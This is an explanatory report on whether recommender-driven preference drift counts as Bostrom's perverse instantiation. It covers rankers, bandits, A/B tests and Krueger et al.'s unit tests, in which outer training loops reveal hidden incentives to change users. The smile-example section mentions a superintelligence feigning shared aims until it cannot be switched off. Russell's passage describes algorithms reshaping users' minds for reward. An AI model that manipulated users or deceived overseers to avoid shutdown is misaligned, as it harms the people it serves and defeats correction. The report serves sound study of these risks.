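# Does preference drift caused by simple recommender algorithms count as perverse instantiation?

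## What perverse instantiation means and why recommender feeds are compared to it

Perverse instantiation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for meeting a goal's stated criterion in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. He introduced it in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about hypothetical machines that far surpass humans in almost every kind of thinking. Writers on artificial intelligence have since looked for real cases, and one candidate is the recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products people see on sites such as YouTube or Facebook. Some researchers hold that this software changes what people like, making them easier to satisfy. The comparison is awkward because the machine in Bostrom's example finds and adopts a clever method, while much recommender software only estimates which item a person will click next.

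### The smile example

In one example, programmers give a superintelligent machine the goal of making people smile, presumably expecting it to tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains that paralysis is a more efficient way to produce smiles than telling jokes.

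The programmers might try to patch the goal. Bostrom considers the wording "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles", which the machine can satisfy by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles. He goes through several more patches and also considers the goal "make us happy", which the machine meets by implanting electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each patch rules out one method but leaves the machine free to look for another. Danaher attributes the problem to the human habit of filtering out possibilities that seem too strange to consider. People don't think to forbid those possibilities, and a machine may have no such filter.

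The idea is much older than the term. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, points out in *Superintelligence 12* that genies are famous for granting wishes this way and that King Midas had a similar problem. Other researchers use the term "literalness". Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, collect several examples, including one from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which a machine makes all people happy by killing everyone, since nobody is then left to be unhappy. They doubt that a better description of the goal would be enough, because even if psychologists replaced "happy" with a well-researched notion of flourishing, killing everyone would still satisfy "make all people flourish".

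Bostrom accepts that a machine this clever may know what its programmers meant. But they gave it the goal of making people smile, not the goal of doing what they meant, so it would use this knowledge only to serve the goal it has. For instance, it could pretend to share the programmers' aims until they could no longer switch it off.

### The four parts of the definition

Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation from the second edition of his book. The definition describes a superintelligence "discovering" a way to meet its final goal's criteria that goes against what the programmers intended when they set the goal. This sets three conditions: the system discovers a method, the method satisfies the goal's criteria, and the method violates the programmers' intentions. The chapter containing the definition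 adds a fourth condition, malignance.

In perverse instantiation, unlike ordinary malfunction, the machine satisfies the criterion it was given. The machine that paralyses faces succeeds by the only measure it was built to meet, whereas one that told jokes nobody laughed at would have failed.

A system's success is perverse only from the human point of view, because it violates what people intended. Wolf-Brenner finds this part of the definition vague, because people often use AI systems to find solutions they have not thought of. People disagree about how strictly to read the intention requirement.

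Bostrom treats perverse instantiation as one of several "malignant failure modes", and Grace's summary explains malignant as involving human extinction. Such a failure allows no second try. It also presupposes a great deal of success, since only an extraordinarily competent machine could fail on that scale. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*, an article based on an interview with Bostrom, contrasts a dumb AI, which might crash the stock market, with a superintelligent one, which could end civilization.

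The discovery condition causes most of the difficulty with recommender systems. In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015; transcript on Amara), Bostrom tells a slightly different version of the smile story. While the machine is weak, it does useful or amusing things that make its user smile. Once it becomes superintelligent, "it realizes that there is a more effective way to achieve this goal", which is to take control of the world and put electrodes into people's facial muscles. Later writers use similar verbs. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a machine "noticing" that filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans would satisfy its specification even better. To realize or notice this, a machine needs some representation of the method and its effects.

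Yet the same talk gives a description that assumes less about the machine. Bostrom warns his audience against anthropomorphizing, calls the smile story one of his "cartoon examples", and asks them to think of intelligence as "an optimization process", one that steers the future towards particular outcomes. His general lesson is that anyone who builds a powerful optimization process to maximise some quantity should make sure the quantity includes everything they care about. This lesson applies even if the process doesn't realize anything. A reader who starts from it will therefore look only for a process that strongly maximises a badly chosen quantity, rather than for a mind that finds a method, as in the smile story.

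### Russell's claim about content-selection algorithms

The best-known statement of the recommender case comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes the central passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). The designers of algorithms that select social media content typically want to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the algorithm presents. Russell writes that the solution "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to present things the user likes to click on. Once the algorithm can predict what someone will click on, it can keep supplying it, and the company earns more. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that it is hard to imagine which articles a die-hard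 centrist would reliably click. In his account, the algorithm, "like any rational entity", learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximise its own reward.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (Freitas-Groff, 2021) asks readers of an online forum what supports the passage and quotes more of it, including Russell's list of the results: the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. Russell then asks what "a really intelligent algorithm" could do. His argument is that if a few lines of code already reshape people in order to score well, a capable system given a poor goal should do so far more thoroughly.

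Predictability makes money for the company because the feed chooses what to show. It isn't enough by itself, since a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing. Suppose a feed draws on ten subjects. One reader clicks on one in ten items on every subject, while a second clicks on four in ten items about a single political cause and ignores the other nine subjects. If the feed picked items at random, the first reader would click more than twice as often as the second. Once the feed shows the second reader little besides that cause, the second reader clicks about four times as often as the first. A feed that could turn readers of the first kind into readers of the second would collect many more clicks.

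The argument up to this point concerns what would raise the number of clicks. The sentence about the rational entity adds the claim that the algorithm learns to do it. In the same passage, Russell says that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent", and in a talk reported in Computing's *Social media* he said, "They don't even know that humans exist or have minds." These descriptions are hard to reconcile with the claim about learning, because something that has no information about minds does not seem like something that would modify them as a strategy.

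Other accounts also have the problem of using verbs that imply intent. CITRIS, a Berkeley research centre, wrote in a news report on a study by a team that included Russell that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" users' preferences, beliefs and mood. Franklin (2022), in slides for an AI safety workshop, calls the changes in users "often unintended", but says they benefit the systems' owners by making users more predictable. He then asks whether an AI system would have an incentive to intend them.

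Freitas-Groff raises a different doubt. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change preferences, but questions whether existing ones do. He also notes that when a feed introduces someone to a channel and they then follow it, the feed may only have given them information, without changing what they want. This report uses *drift* only for a change in users' preferences caused by what the system shows them.

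### Rankers, bandits, A/B tests and planners

Whether Russell's wording fits depends on what kind of software is at work, and "the algorithm" covers several kinds.

A video app has far more videos than a screen can hold, and the *ranker* is the part of the recommender system that chooses among them. It uses records of what the user and many others did before to make a prediction for each candidate video, such as a 6 per cent chance that the user will click on it, and puts the videos with the highest predictions at the top. The *score* is the measured quantity that the company adjusts the system to raise, such as clicks or minutes watched. In the simplest arrangement, which this report calls a one-step ranker, the adjustment takes account only of the immediate response to each item. If showing a video today makes the user more eager for similar videos next month, the calculation that selected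 the video does not include that effect.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what a user is shown from what is known about that user. "Show football clips to anyone who watched one yesterday" is a policy, and so is an entire trained ranker with millions of adjustable numbers. The word doesn't imply deliberation, so even a thermostat has a policy in this sense.

A *bandit* is a learning method that tries several options, records the immediate payoff of each and increasingly chooses the better ones. It is named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler faced with several machines must find out which pays best. Suppose an editor has written three headlines for one story. The bandit shows each to a few hundred readers and records that 3, 5 and 8 per cent of them click. From then on it mostly shows the third headline, but occasionally tries the others in case the early figures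 were misleading. It needs no information about why people click. Like the one-step ranker, it does not record how a headline affects its readers over the following month.

An *A/B test* compares whole policies. The company randomly divides its users into two groups, runs policy A on one and policy B on the other for some weeks, and keeps the policy that scores higher. Because the test runs for weeks, it can register effects that build up slowly, including the effects of shifts in users' tastes, even if neither policy contains a prediction of them.

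Reinforcement learning on long-run reward falls between these methods and planning. It adjusts a system to increase the sum of present and later rewards. Describing even these systems as having aims can be misleading. A speaker in the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* remarks that two popular kinds of reinforcement learner "don't even have a representation of the objective at all". The training process supplies the reward, which shapes the learner's behavior.

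A *planner* predicts the consequences of possible actions and uses those predictions to choose among them, as a chess program does when it examines replies several moves ahead. To plan changes in a person, a system would need a *world model* of that person, meaning information that can be used to predict how the system's actions would change them. This information can be more or less complete. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) compares hypothetical video recommenders that start with no information about the user with others that have information about the user's preferences, irrationalities or whole pattern of behaviour. It warns that a system with information about the irrationalities can exploit them from the start.

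The same drift could come about in any of these three ways. A woman might at first click on calm and angry political clips about equally, then click on angry ones far more after three months of seeing mostly those. A ranker that only reacts would have shown her each angry clip because it was slightly more likely, by the ranker's prediction, to get a click at that moment than the alternatives. Her new taste would then have appeared in the records, and the ranker would have adjusted to it as it would to any other fact about her. Under selection, the company might have run two rankers side by side for three months and kept the one that showed more angry clips, because its users were clicking more by the end. A planner would have predicted before the first clip that a run of angry clips would change her taste, and would have chosen the run for that reason. She might see exactly the same clips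 in all three cases, but the reasons for showing them would differ.

### Means or by-product

Several people in the forum discussion that Freitas-Groff started had trouble with the word "intentionally". One thought it was the interesting part of Russell's claim. Another did not see how any model then in use could be said to have goals, and suggested that intention did not matter if changing users was a good way to do well in training. The reply replaced the word with a question about explanation: when training selects one model over another, does the best explanation of that model's success include the change in users' preferences?

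As a test, the same commenter asked whether training would produce a model that showed extreme political content less often if that content did not make people's views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would produce the same model, because extreme content also attracts immediate clicks.

Drift is a *means* if its effect on the score explains why the behaviour was chosen or kept. Otherwise it is a *by-product*, however large the drift and however much the company earns from it. This distinction does not depend on whether software can intend anything. If the commenter's guess is right, the recommender shows the extreme content in that example because it gets immediate clicks, and the change in users is a by-product. If the recommender had dropped the content once it stopped making users more predictable, the change would have been a means.

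In the smile example, the machine paralyses people's faces because it predicts the effect, so the paralysis is clearly a means to its goal. With recommender systems, the answer may differ between reaction, selection, long-run reward and planning, because each puts items on the screen for a different reason. Even where preference drift is a means, it is an open question whether Bostrom's "discovering" requires a machine that predicts the result, or whether it also covers a company finding the method through an A/B test when nothing in the system represents that method.

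## How a one-step ranker changes tastes without predicting the change

Most recommender systems in use are close to one-step rankers. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe ranking by predicted engagement as the basic strategy and say that reinforcement learning remains largely experimental in this field. The standard ranker has no information about how its choices change people, but it can still change them a great deal because its estimates and the user's tastes influence each other.

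### How the estimate and the taste form a loop

Consider a feed that shows one item at a time, the one with the highest estimated click chance. The user clicks or doesn't, and the ranker moves its estimate for that item towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a click and 0 for a skip, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each result moves the estimate. If the old estimate is 0.50 and *a* is 0.1, a click raises it to 0.55 and a skip lowers it to 0.45. Estimates for items that did not appear stay the same. This is the basic bandit update, and *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) describes the same cycle of recommending, recording a click or a skip, and updating.

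Meanwhile, seeing the item may change the user. A simple rule for this has the same shape:

new taste = old taste + *b* × (item − old taste)

Here the user's taste and the item are positions on one scale, for instance from 0 for calm political clips to 1 for angry ones. The user's sensitivity is *b*. If *b* is 0.1, a user at 0.30 who watches a clip at 0.80 moves a tenth of the way toward it, to 0.35.

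The ranker's estimates determine which item appears, the item changes the user's taste, the taste affects the chance of a click, and the click changes the estimate. But the ranker's rule does not include *b* or any other term for what the user will like later. It counts a click as 1 whether the user has always liked such clips or came to like them in the past week.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a fuller version of this loop, in which lists of numbers describe both items and tastes. Their bandit estimates tastes on the assumption that they never change, but the simulated user's tastes move towards every item shown. They call the effects on the user "unintended consequences", or side effects. The false assumption does little damage to the bandit's accuracy, because the estimate and the taste agree wherever the system settles.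 The bandit then describes the user's tastes correctly but has no record that it changed them.

The user's final taste depends on how strongly the bandit favours the items that look best. Lankireddy and colleagues control this with a single setting. At zero, the bandit shows all items equally often, and as the setting rises, it concentrates on the leading item. They show that below a certain value there is only one possible end point, so the user's initial taste has no effect on the final one. Above a critical value there can be several. In one simulation with three items, users with three different starting tastes all converged on the same point when the setting was 7, but on different points when it was 8. When there are several end points, the early clicks, which reflect the initial taste, determine which item the bandit favours, and the user grows to prefer that item. How fast the user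 changes relative to the bandit affects the route but not the set of possible end points.

### A worked example with two items

Suppose a feed has only two items. Item A starts with a click chance of 0.50, and each showing adds 0.01 until it reaches 0.60. Item B starts at 0.40, and each showing adds 0.05 until it reaches 0.90. An item's click chance changes only when the feed shows it. The table gives the results of showing only A or only B.

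| Showing | Click chance, A only | Click chance, B only | Expected clicks so far, A only | Expected clicks so far, B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 3.71 | 3.85 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 6.05 | 7.15 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 59.45 | 87.25 |

A one-step ranker that is always given the exact current click chances compares 0.50 with 0.40 and shows A. That raises A to 0.51, so A's lead grows and the ranker shows it again. After ten showings A has reached 0.60, where it stays, while B remains at 0.40. The user has drifted towards A, and the ranker will never show B because it compares only the next showing of each item. Over 100 showings it collects about 59 clicks. Showing only B would have brought about 87, and its running total would never have been more than a fifth of a click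 behind.

Suppose instead that the feed shows B three times at the start, perhaps because of a promotion or a software fault. The first two showings bring B level with A at 0.50, and the third raises it to 0.55. The same ranker now shows B, because 0.55 is higher than 0.50. After seven more showings, B reaches 0.90. The company earns far more and the user has changed far more, although the ranker's rule is the same.

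Bandits routinely produce such chance showings through their occasional trials. If a bandit tried B once in every twenty showings, each trial would add 0.05 to B's click chance, and the fifth would lift it to 0.65, above A's limit of 0.60. A bandit with access to the current click chances would switch to B after about 100 showings. One that used the average of all past clicks would need about nine trials, because the average includes early trials, when the user liked B less. Both calculations assume that the user keeps the new taste between trials. If it faded within twenty showings, B might never catch up.

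The example belongs to a class of problems called rising rested bandits, in which an option's payoff grows only when someone chooses it. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, restate an earlier theorem that the best plan is to choose the option with the largest total payoff over the whole period and stay with it throughout. In the example, that option is A for a period of five showings and B for a period of seven or more. They also prove that no learning method can be sure of coming close to the best plan. For any method and any number of showings, there is a pair of options on which the method falls short by roughly one click in every 64 showings, even if growth never speeds up. Two options can look identical for a long time before one of them improves, so continuing to test a weak option may waste showings, but dropping it may mean missing the better one.

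*Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) tests this on a pair of options where the better one looks better only after many showings. Most of the standard algorithms were still losing reward at a steady rate by the end, and one that did adapt began only after about 100,000 rounds. So a ranker that misses B does so partly because its rule doesn't account for the future and partly because clicks alone may not show in time which taste will grow.

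A one-step policy can miss out on later reward even when tastes don't change. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which tastes are fixed but users leave after an item they dislike. Half of them like one category with a probability of 0.95, and the other half like it with a probability of 0.1. A one-step policy always recommends a different category, which has a better average, but always showing the first category earns more because half the users stay for a long time. In the A and B example, by contrast, the greater later reward comes from changing the user.

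### Freezing tastes to tell means from by-product

We can settle whether the drift is a means by asking what the ranker would have done if showing an item did not affect the user. The click chances would then have stayed at 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B.

If the user's tastes had been frozen, the ranker would still have shown A every time in the run that starts with A. The rise from 0.50 to 0.60 did not affect its choices, so the drift is a by-product. In the run that starts with three chance showings of B, frozen tastes would have left B at 0.40, and the ranker would have returned to A. Instead, it keeps showing B because the user has changed, and in this sense it exploits the drift.

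However, the ranker did not choose items in order to cause the drift. The three showings happened for some other reason, and the ranker would have responded the same way if a film or a friend had raised the user's interest in B to 0.55. The later rise to 0.90 doesn't explain its choices either, because the ranker would have kept showing B even if the user's tastes had stayed at 0.55 for B and 0.50 for A.

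This run is harder to classify than the one that stays with A. The first part of the drift explains why the ranker keeps showing B, as the definition of a means requires. But the ranker never shows B because of the change in taste that doing so will cause. A shopkeeper might order more of a brand of coffee after a supplier's free samples have given customers a taste for it. Handing out samples to create that taste is different, even if sales end up the same. One-step learners can come to act for later reward when an outer process selects among them, but this loop contains no such process.

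The amount of drift is therefore poor evidence about its cause. In the run with the random showings, the user's probability of clicking B rises by 0.50, five times the rise for A in the other run. The ranker doesn't predict the user's future tastes in either run. Its success doesn't show that it could, since there is a theorem that competence at one-step tasks does not imply a world model.

### When interest runs to an extreme

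The two items in the example have upper limits. Without them, the loop could in principle move a user's interest any distance. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, studied when this happens in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They describe a user's interest in an item as a number that is positive if the user likes it and negative if not. They treat this number as a dynamical system, meaning that its next value depends on its present one. Interest is "weakly degenerate" if its distance from the starting value exceeds any given limit at some point, even if it later falls back. It is "strongly degenerate" if the distance eventually stays above any given limit.

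To separate the user's contribution from the ranker's, they first consider a feed that shows a single item forever. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy requires only a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, each step is limited in size and, when interest is high or low enough, the average step moves it further toward that extreme by at least some fixed amount. Interest then goes to one extreme or the other and stays there.

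In a linear version of the model, whether interest settles or keeps growing depends on the user. Each showing changes interest to (1 + *k*) times its old value plus a constant. If *k* is 0.1 and the constant is zero, an interest of 1 becomes 1.1, then 1.21, and passes 2 after eight showings. If *k* is −0.1 and the constant is 0.1, interest settles at 1 wherever it begins. Interest settles for any *k* between −2 and 0, however the ranker selects items. If *k* is positive, interest grows exponentially, and a ranker can only slow the growth, by showing the item less often.

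Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user and several rankers. At each of 5,000 time steps, the ranker showed the user five of 100 items. The chance of a click was 50 per cent at an interest of 0 and 73 per cent at an interest of 1. A click changed the user's interest in the item by a small fixed amount, and not clicking a shown item changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. If a click raises interest in an item, the user's interest will on average grow when the chance of a click is above 50 per cent and shrink when it is below, so the threshold is built into the simulated user.

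The paper states that interest in every item goes to an extreme under this rule. But it draws the steps at random from −0.01 to 0.01, and the conditions for strong degeneracy hold only for positive steps. When the step is negative, a click lowers interest and a miss raises it, which pulls interest back towards the middle.

They compared five ways of choosing items:

- *Random* picks any five.
- *Oracle* knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five highest. It is a one-step ranker with perfect information.
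- *UCB* (upper confidence bound), a bandit, ranks items by their average click rate plus a bonus for items it has rarely shown, and tries every new item first.
- *Thompson sampling*, another bandit, draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record so far and shows the items with the highest draws.
- *Optimal Oracle* ignores current interest and shows the items with the largest steps, those for which interest moves fastest.

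The user's interests moved away from their starting values fastest under Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Under every method except Random, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

Optimal Oracle is the only one of the five recommenders that uses drift as a means. It ranks items by how much they change the user's tastes, and there would be no reason to do that if tastes were fixed. Oracle and the two bandits use only present interest or past clicks, yet they also narrow the user's interests. Even showing items at random produced some drift, though much more slowly. With a user like this, ranking for drift makes it happen sooner but isn't needed to cause it.

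Exploration does not always slow drift. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to Oracle's ranking, drift sped up, because chance sometimes put a faster-moving item on the screen and Oracle then kept it there. The three chance showings of B have the same effect in the worked example. Larger amounts of noise slowed drift again. A bigger stock of items slowed drift under the bandits, which had more to try out, but gave the two oracles more fast-moving items to find. Growing the stock in proportion to time stopped drift under Thompson sampling, and slower growth was enough for UCB and Random, but neither rate stopped it under the two oracles. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly and that they treated items and users as independent of each other.

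### How much depends on the assumed user

All these results combine a ranker with a rule for how people change, and that rule is largely guesswork. It affects both how much drift occurs and whether a system would gain anything by seeking it.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) uses a rule called biased assimilation, in which a user's taste moves towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and moves further the stronger the feeling. Dean and Morgenstern measure liking as affinity, which runs from −1 to 1, and prove that if a feed keeps repeating any item with an affinity above zero, the user's taste converges on that item. With a sensitivity of 0.1, an affinity of 0.10 rises to 0.56 after 20 showings and 0.87 after 30. Any mildly liked item ends near the maximum if it is repeated enough, so it hardly matters which one the ranker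 picks, and a planner would gain very little over a one-step ranker. It would gain a lot in the A and B example only because the two items have such different upper limits.

Boredom reverses the feedback loop. Dean and Morgenstern point to evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations. If repetition lowers the chance of a click, a one-step ranker that tracks the drop will recommend something else, without anyone having designed it to provide variety.

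People may also notice the drift and resist it. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model users who click less once their opinions have moved too far from where they started. After a click, a user's opinion becomes a mixture of their original view, the views of people around them and the recommended item. Without a click, only the first two influence it. A passive user clicks at a constant rate, while a reactive user divides their click rate by a fixed number each time their opinion is too far from their original view. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a reactive user's click rate falls to zero if the platform keeps recommending the same item and clicking at a constant rate would move the user's opinion too far.

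Suppose a user with no social network has an original opinion of 0 and is recommended an item at 1, and that the original and current opinions each have a weight of 0.3. A user who always clicks ends at an opinion of about 0.57, one who clicks half the time averages about 0.33, and a reactive user returns to 0. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), which uses an earlier version of the model with no social network, also finds that passive users drift most. With a network, reactive users still drift somewhat, because the people around them keep clicking and pass on their changed opinions.

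In this model, drift never raises the score, so it could not be a means to more clicks. Passive users click at the same rate whatever their opinions are, and reactive users click less because of the drift. But the model assumes this outcome from the start, just as Jiang and colleagues' model assumes that liked items become better liked.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) warns that modelling choices critically shape what recommender simulations produce. In its simulations, users take an item from the ranked list with a set probability and otherwise choose for themselves, so at a probability of 0.2 only one choice in five passes through the ranker. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) uses language models to play the users. Polarization was higher in every condition with recommendations than without them, but recommendations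 also meant that users saw more content at each step. When the researchers matched the number of exposures, the differences shrank but did not disappear, so part of the effect came from how much users saw rather than from what the ranker selected. Using a language model in place of a formula still requires the assumption that people change as the model does, which is uncertain.

How users' tastes change also matters for preventing harm. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) assumes that users are drawn towards what they see, and finds that adding a penalty for harmful content to the ranker's objective may not alter the best recommendations if the ranker ignores how tastes change. Dean and Morgenstern's method for keeping a user's tastes close to their starting point also relies on knowing those tastes and how recommendations shift them. To prevent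 drift, a company may therefore have to give its system a prediction of how people change, which is also the information a system would need to choose recommendations because they change tastes.

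## How choosing between ranking policies can favour those that change users

A company that compares whole policies does not need to predict how tastes will grow, because each policy's total clicks already reflect that growth. Suppose the company with items A and B runs an A/B test in which one group sees only A and the other only B, and keeps the policy that gets more clicks per user. The table gives the expected clicks for tests of three lengths, first with tastes that change as in the worked example and then with tastes fixed at their starting values.

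| Showings per user | A, tastes change | B, tastes change | A, tastes frozen | B, tastes frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 20 | 11.45 | 15.25 | 10.00 | 8.00 |

A wins the five-showing test, the two tie at six showings, and B wins easily over twenty. If users' tastes stayed fixed, A would win a test of any length. So the company keeps B after a long test because users' tastes change, and drift is here a means to the score. Whether a method found this way meets Bostrom's definition is a separate question.

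The outcome also depends on how the company measures success. If it compared only the clicks on the latest showing, B would lead from the fourth showing onwards, at 0.55 to 0.53. What users have seen before matters too. If they have already spent a long time with A, their chance of clicking it has reached its limit of 0.60, and this earlier drift caused by A means that B needs nine showings instead of six to catch up. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses a related problem, using a model in which users can leave. An A/B test measures a new algorithm on the mix of users that the old one has retained, because the new one has not yet had time to change that mix.

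### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when an automatic process chooses between policies. They begin with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting more skilfully or by changing its users to make them easier to predict, and both kinds of improvement count equally. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Preference drift is one example, and another is a change in who uses the service, such as when unpredictable users give up and leave.

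They use four terms for incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the A and B example, the incentive to show B is present over any period of seven or more showings. It is hidden from the one-step ranker but revealed to a process that keeps the policies that win twenty-showing tests. That process still will not pursue it if every policy in the tests is a variant of "show A".

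A behaviour may still happen incidentally when the incentive for it is hidden, as drift does under a one-step ranker. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding a system's incentive to change people over giving it an incentive to keep them as they are, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument. They worry that engineers may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden. A change to the training method could then reveal the incentive, even if nobody changed the score.

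### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments to find out which methods reveal such incentives. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of software. In each, the learner can raise its score in an intended way or by changing its own future inputs, and it fails the test if it changes those inputs.

The first is a prediction task in which the learner guesses two numbers at each step. The environment draws them at random from bell curves centred on zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the learner's guess for the first number is above 0.5, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the first number but makes the second predictable one step later. A learner that only reduces its present error gains nothing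 from guessing above 0.5.

The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting gives it ½ more reward now than cooperating does, but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ at every step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating resembles showing B, since it lowers the immediate reward but raises later reward by more. The designers want an agent that considers only the present reward, so the agent passes only if it defects.

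Plain learners almost always passed. In the first test, they used ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses slightly to reduce the current error. In the second, they used REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely after a good reward, and gave later rewards zero weight.

### Why population-based training fails

Krueger and colleagues then put the same learners inside an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At a fixed interval, measured in steps, it compares their scores and overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. It then makes small random changes to the settings that govern learning, such as how far each result moves an estimate. The copies include everything a learner has learned, so the outer loop can spread a behaviour directly.

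With large populations, the learners now often failed both tests, although the inner learning rule still gave no weight to the future and the score was the same. The outer loop evaluated each learner by its result on the last step of the interval. A learner that had defected throughout would score −½ on that step, and one that had cooperated throughout would score 0. The outer loop copied the cooperator because its earlier moves had improved its situation, much as the twenty-showing test favours B because the earlier showings of B have changed the user.

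Failures became more common with larger populations, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying. A large population is more likely to contain a few agents that happen to cooperate a lot, and these spread once the outer loop copies them. A short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy before the inner rule pulls the agents back towards defecting.

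Population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop favours cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so tends to be in the better situation. They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores ½ and the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the original defector scores −½ and the copy scores ½. One step later, by the reward table, both score −½ while the remaining cooperators score 0, and the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

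Two further experiments tested the explanations separately. In one, REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon can be enough to produce it.

The other experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agents gave no weight to future rewards and chose an action at random a tenth of the time. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

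If the previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move learns about defecting mainly from streaks of defection, which give −½ a step, and about cooperating mainly from streaks of cooperation, which give 0. In the failing runs, the agent's reward estimates for the two moves stayed close together, at about −0.07. Whenever the estimate for defecting became the higher one, the agent would defect several times in a row. The first defection followed a cooperation and gave ½, but each later one gave −½, which lowered the estimate again.

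These failures appeared only when Krueger and colleagues set up the start of training in a particular way. They gave each agent one artificial memory of a defection that followed a defection and paid −½, and set its first step to follow a cooperation. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect, and even with it only 10 of 30 ended up mostly cooperating. Some of the failures persisted when the runs lasted 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. So a learner designed to ignore the future can behave as if it valued the future even without an outer loop, but the experiment gives little reason to think this happens often. The selection results are stronger evidence because they didn't require a special setup.

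Krueger and colleagues also propose a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners run in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy at every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place, whatever that learner does, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's standing relative to the others. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of the plain learners, except with ten learners and an interval of one step, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent. With Q-learning under context swapping, no agent ended up mostly cooperating.

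### The simulated news feed

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives and the recommender, a small neural network, chooses the article for the top position. The user then clicks on an article, and the recommender learns to predict these clicks.

After each visit, the user type's interest in the topic of the top article always goes up a little, which represents the finding that people are readier to believe a claim they have met before. This is preference drift. The type's loyalty, meaning how often its users visit, also changes in proportion to their interest in the article, which alters the mix of users without changing what any of them wants.

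The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, once with population-based training and once without, using the same random seeds both times. All 20 copies of the environment began with identical users. Every ten steps, the outer loop compared the learners' accuracy and copied the better networks over the worse ones.

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and it changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience, with or without population-based training.

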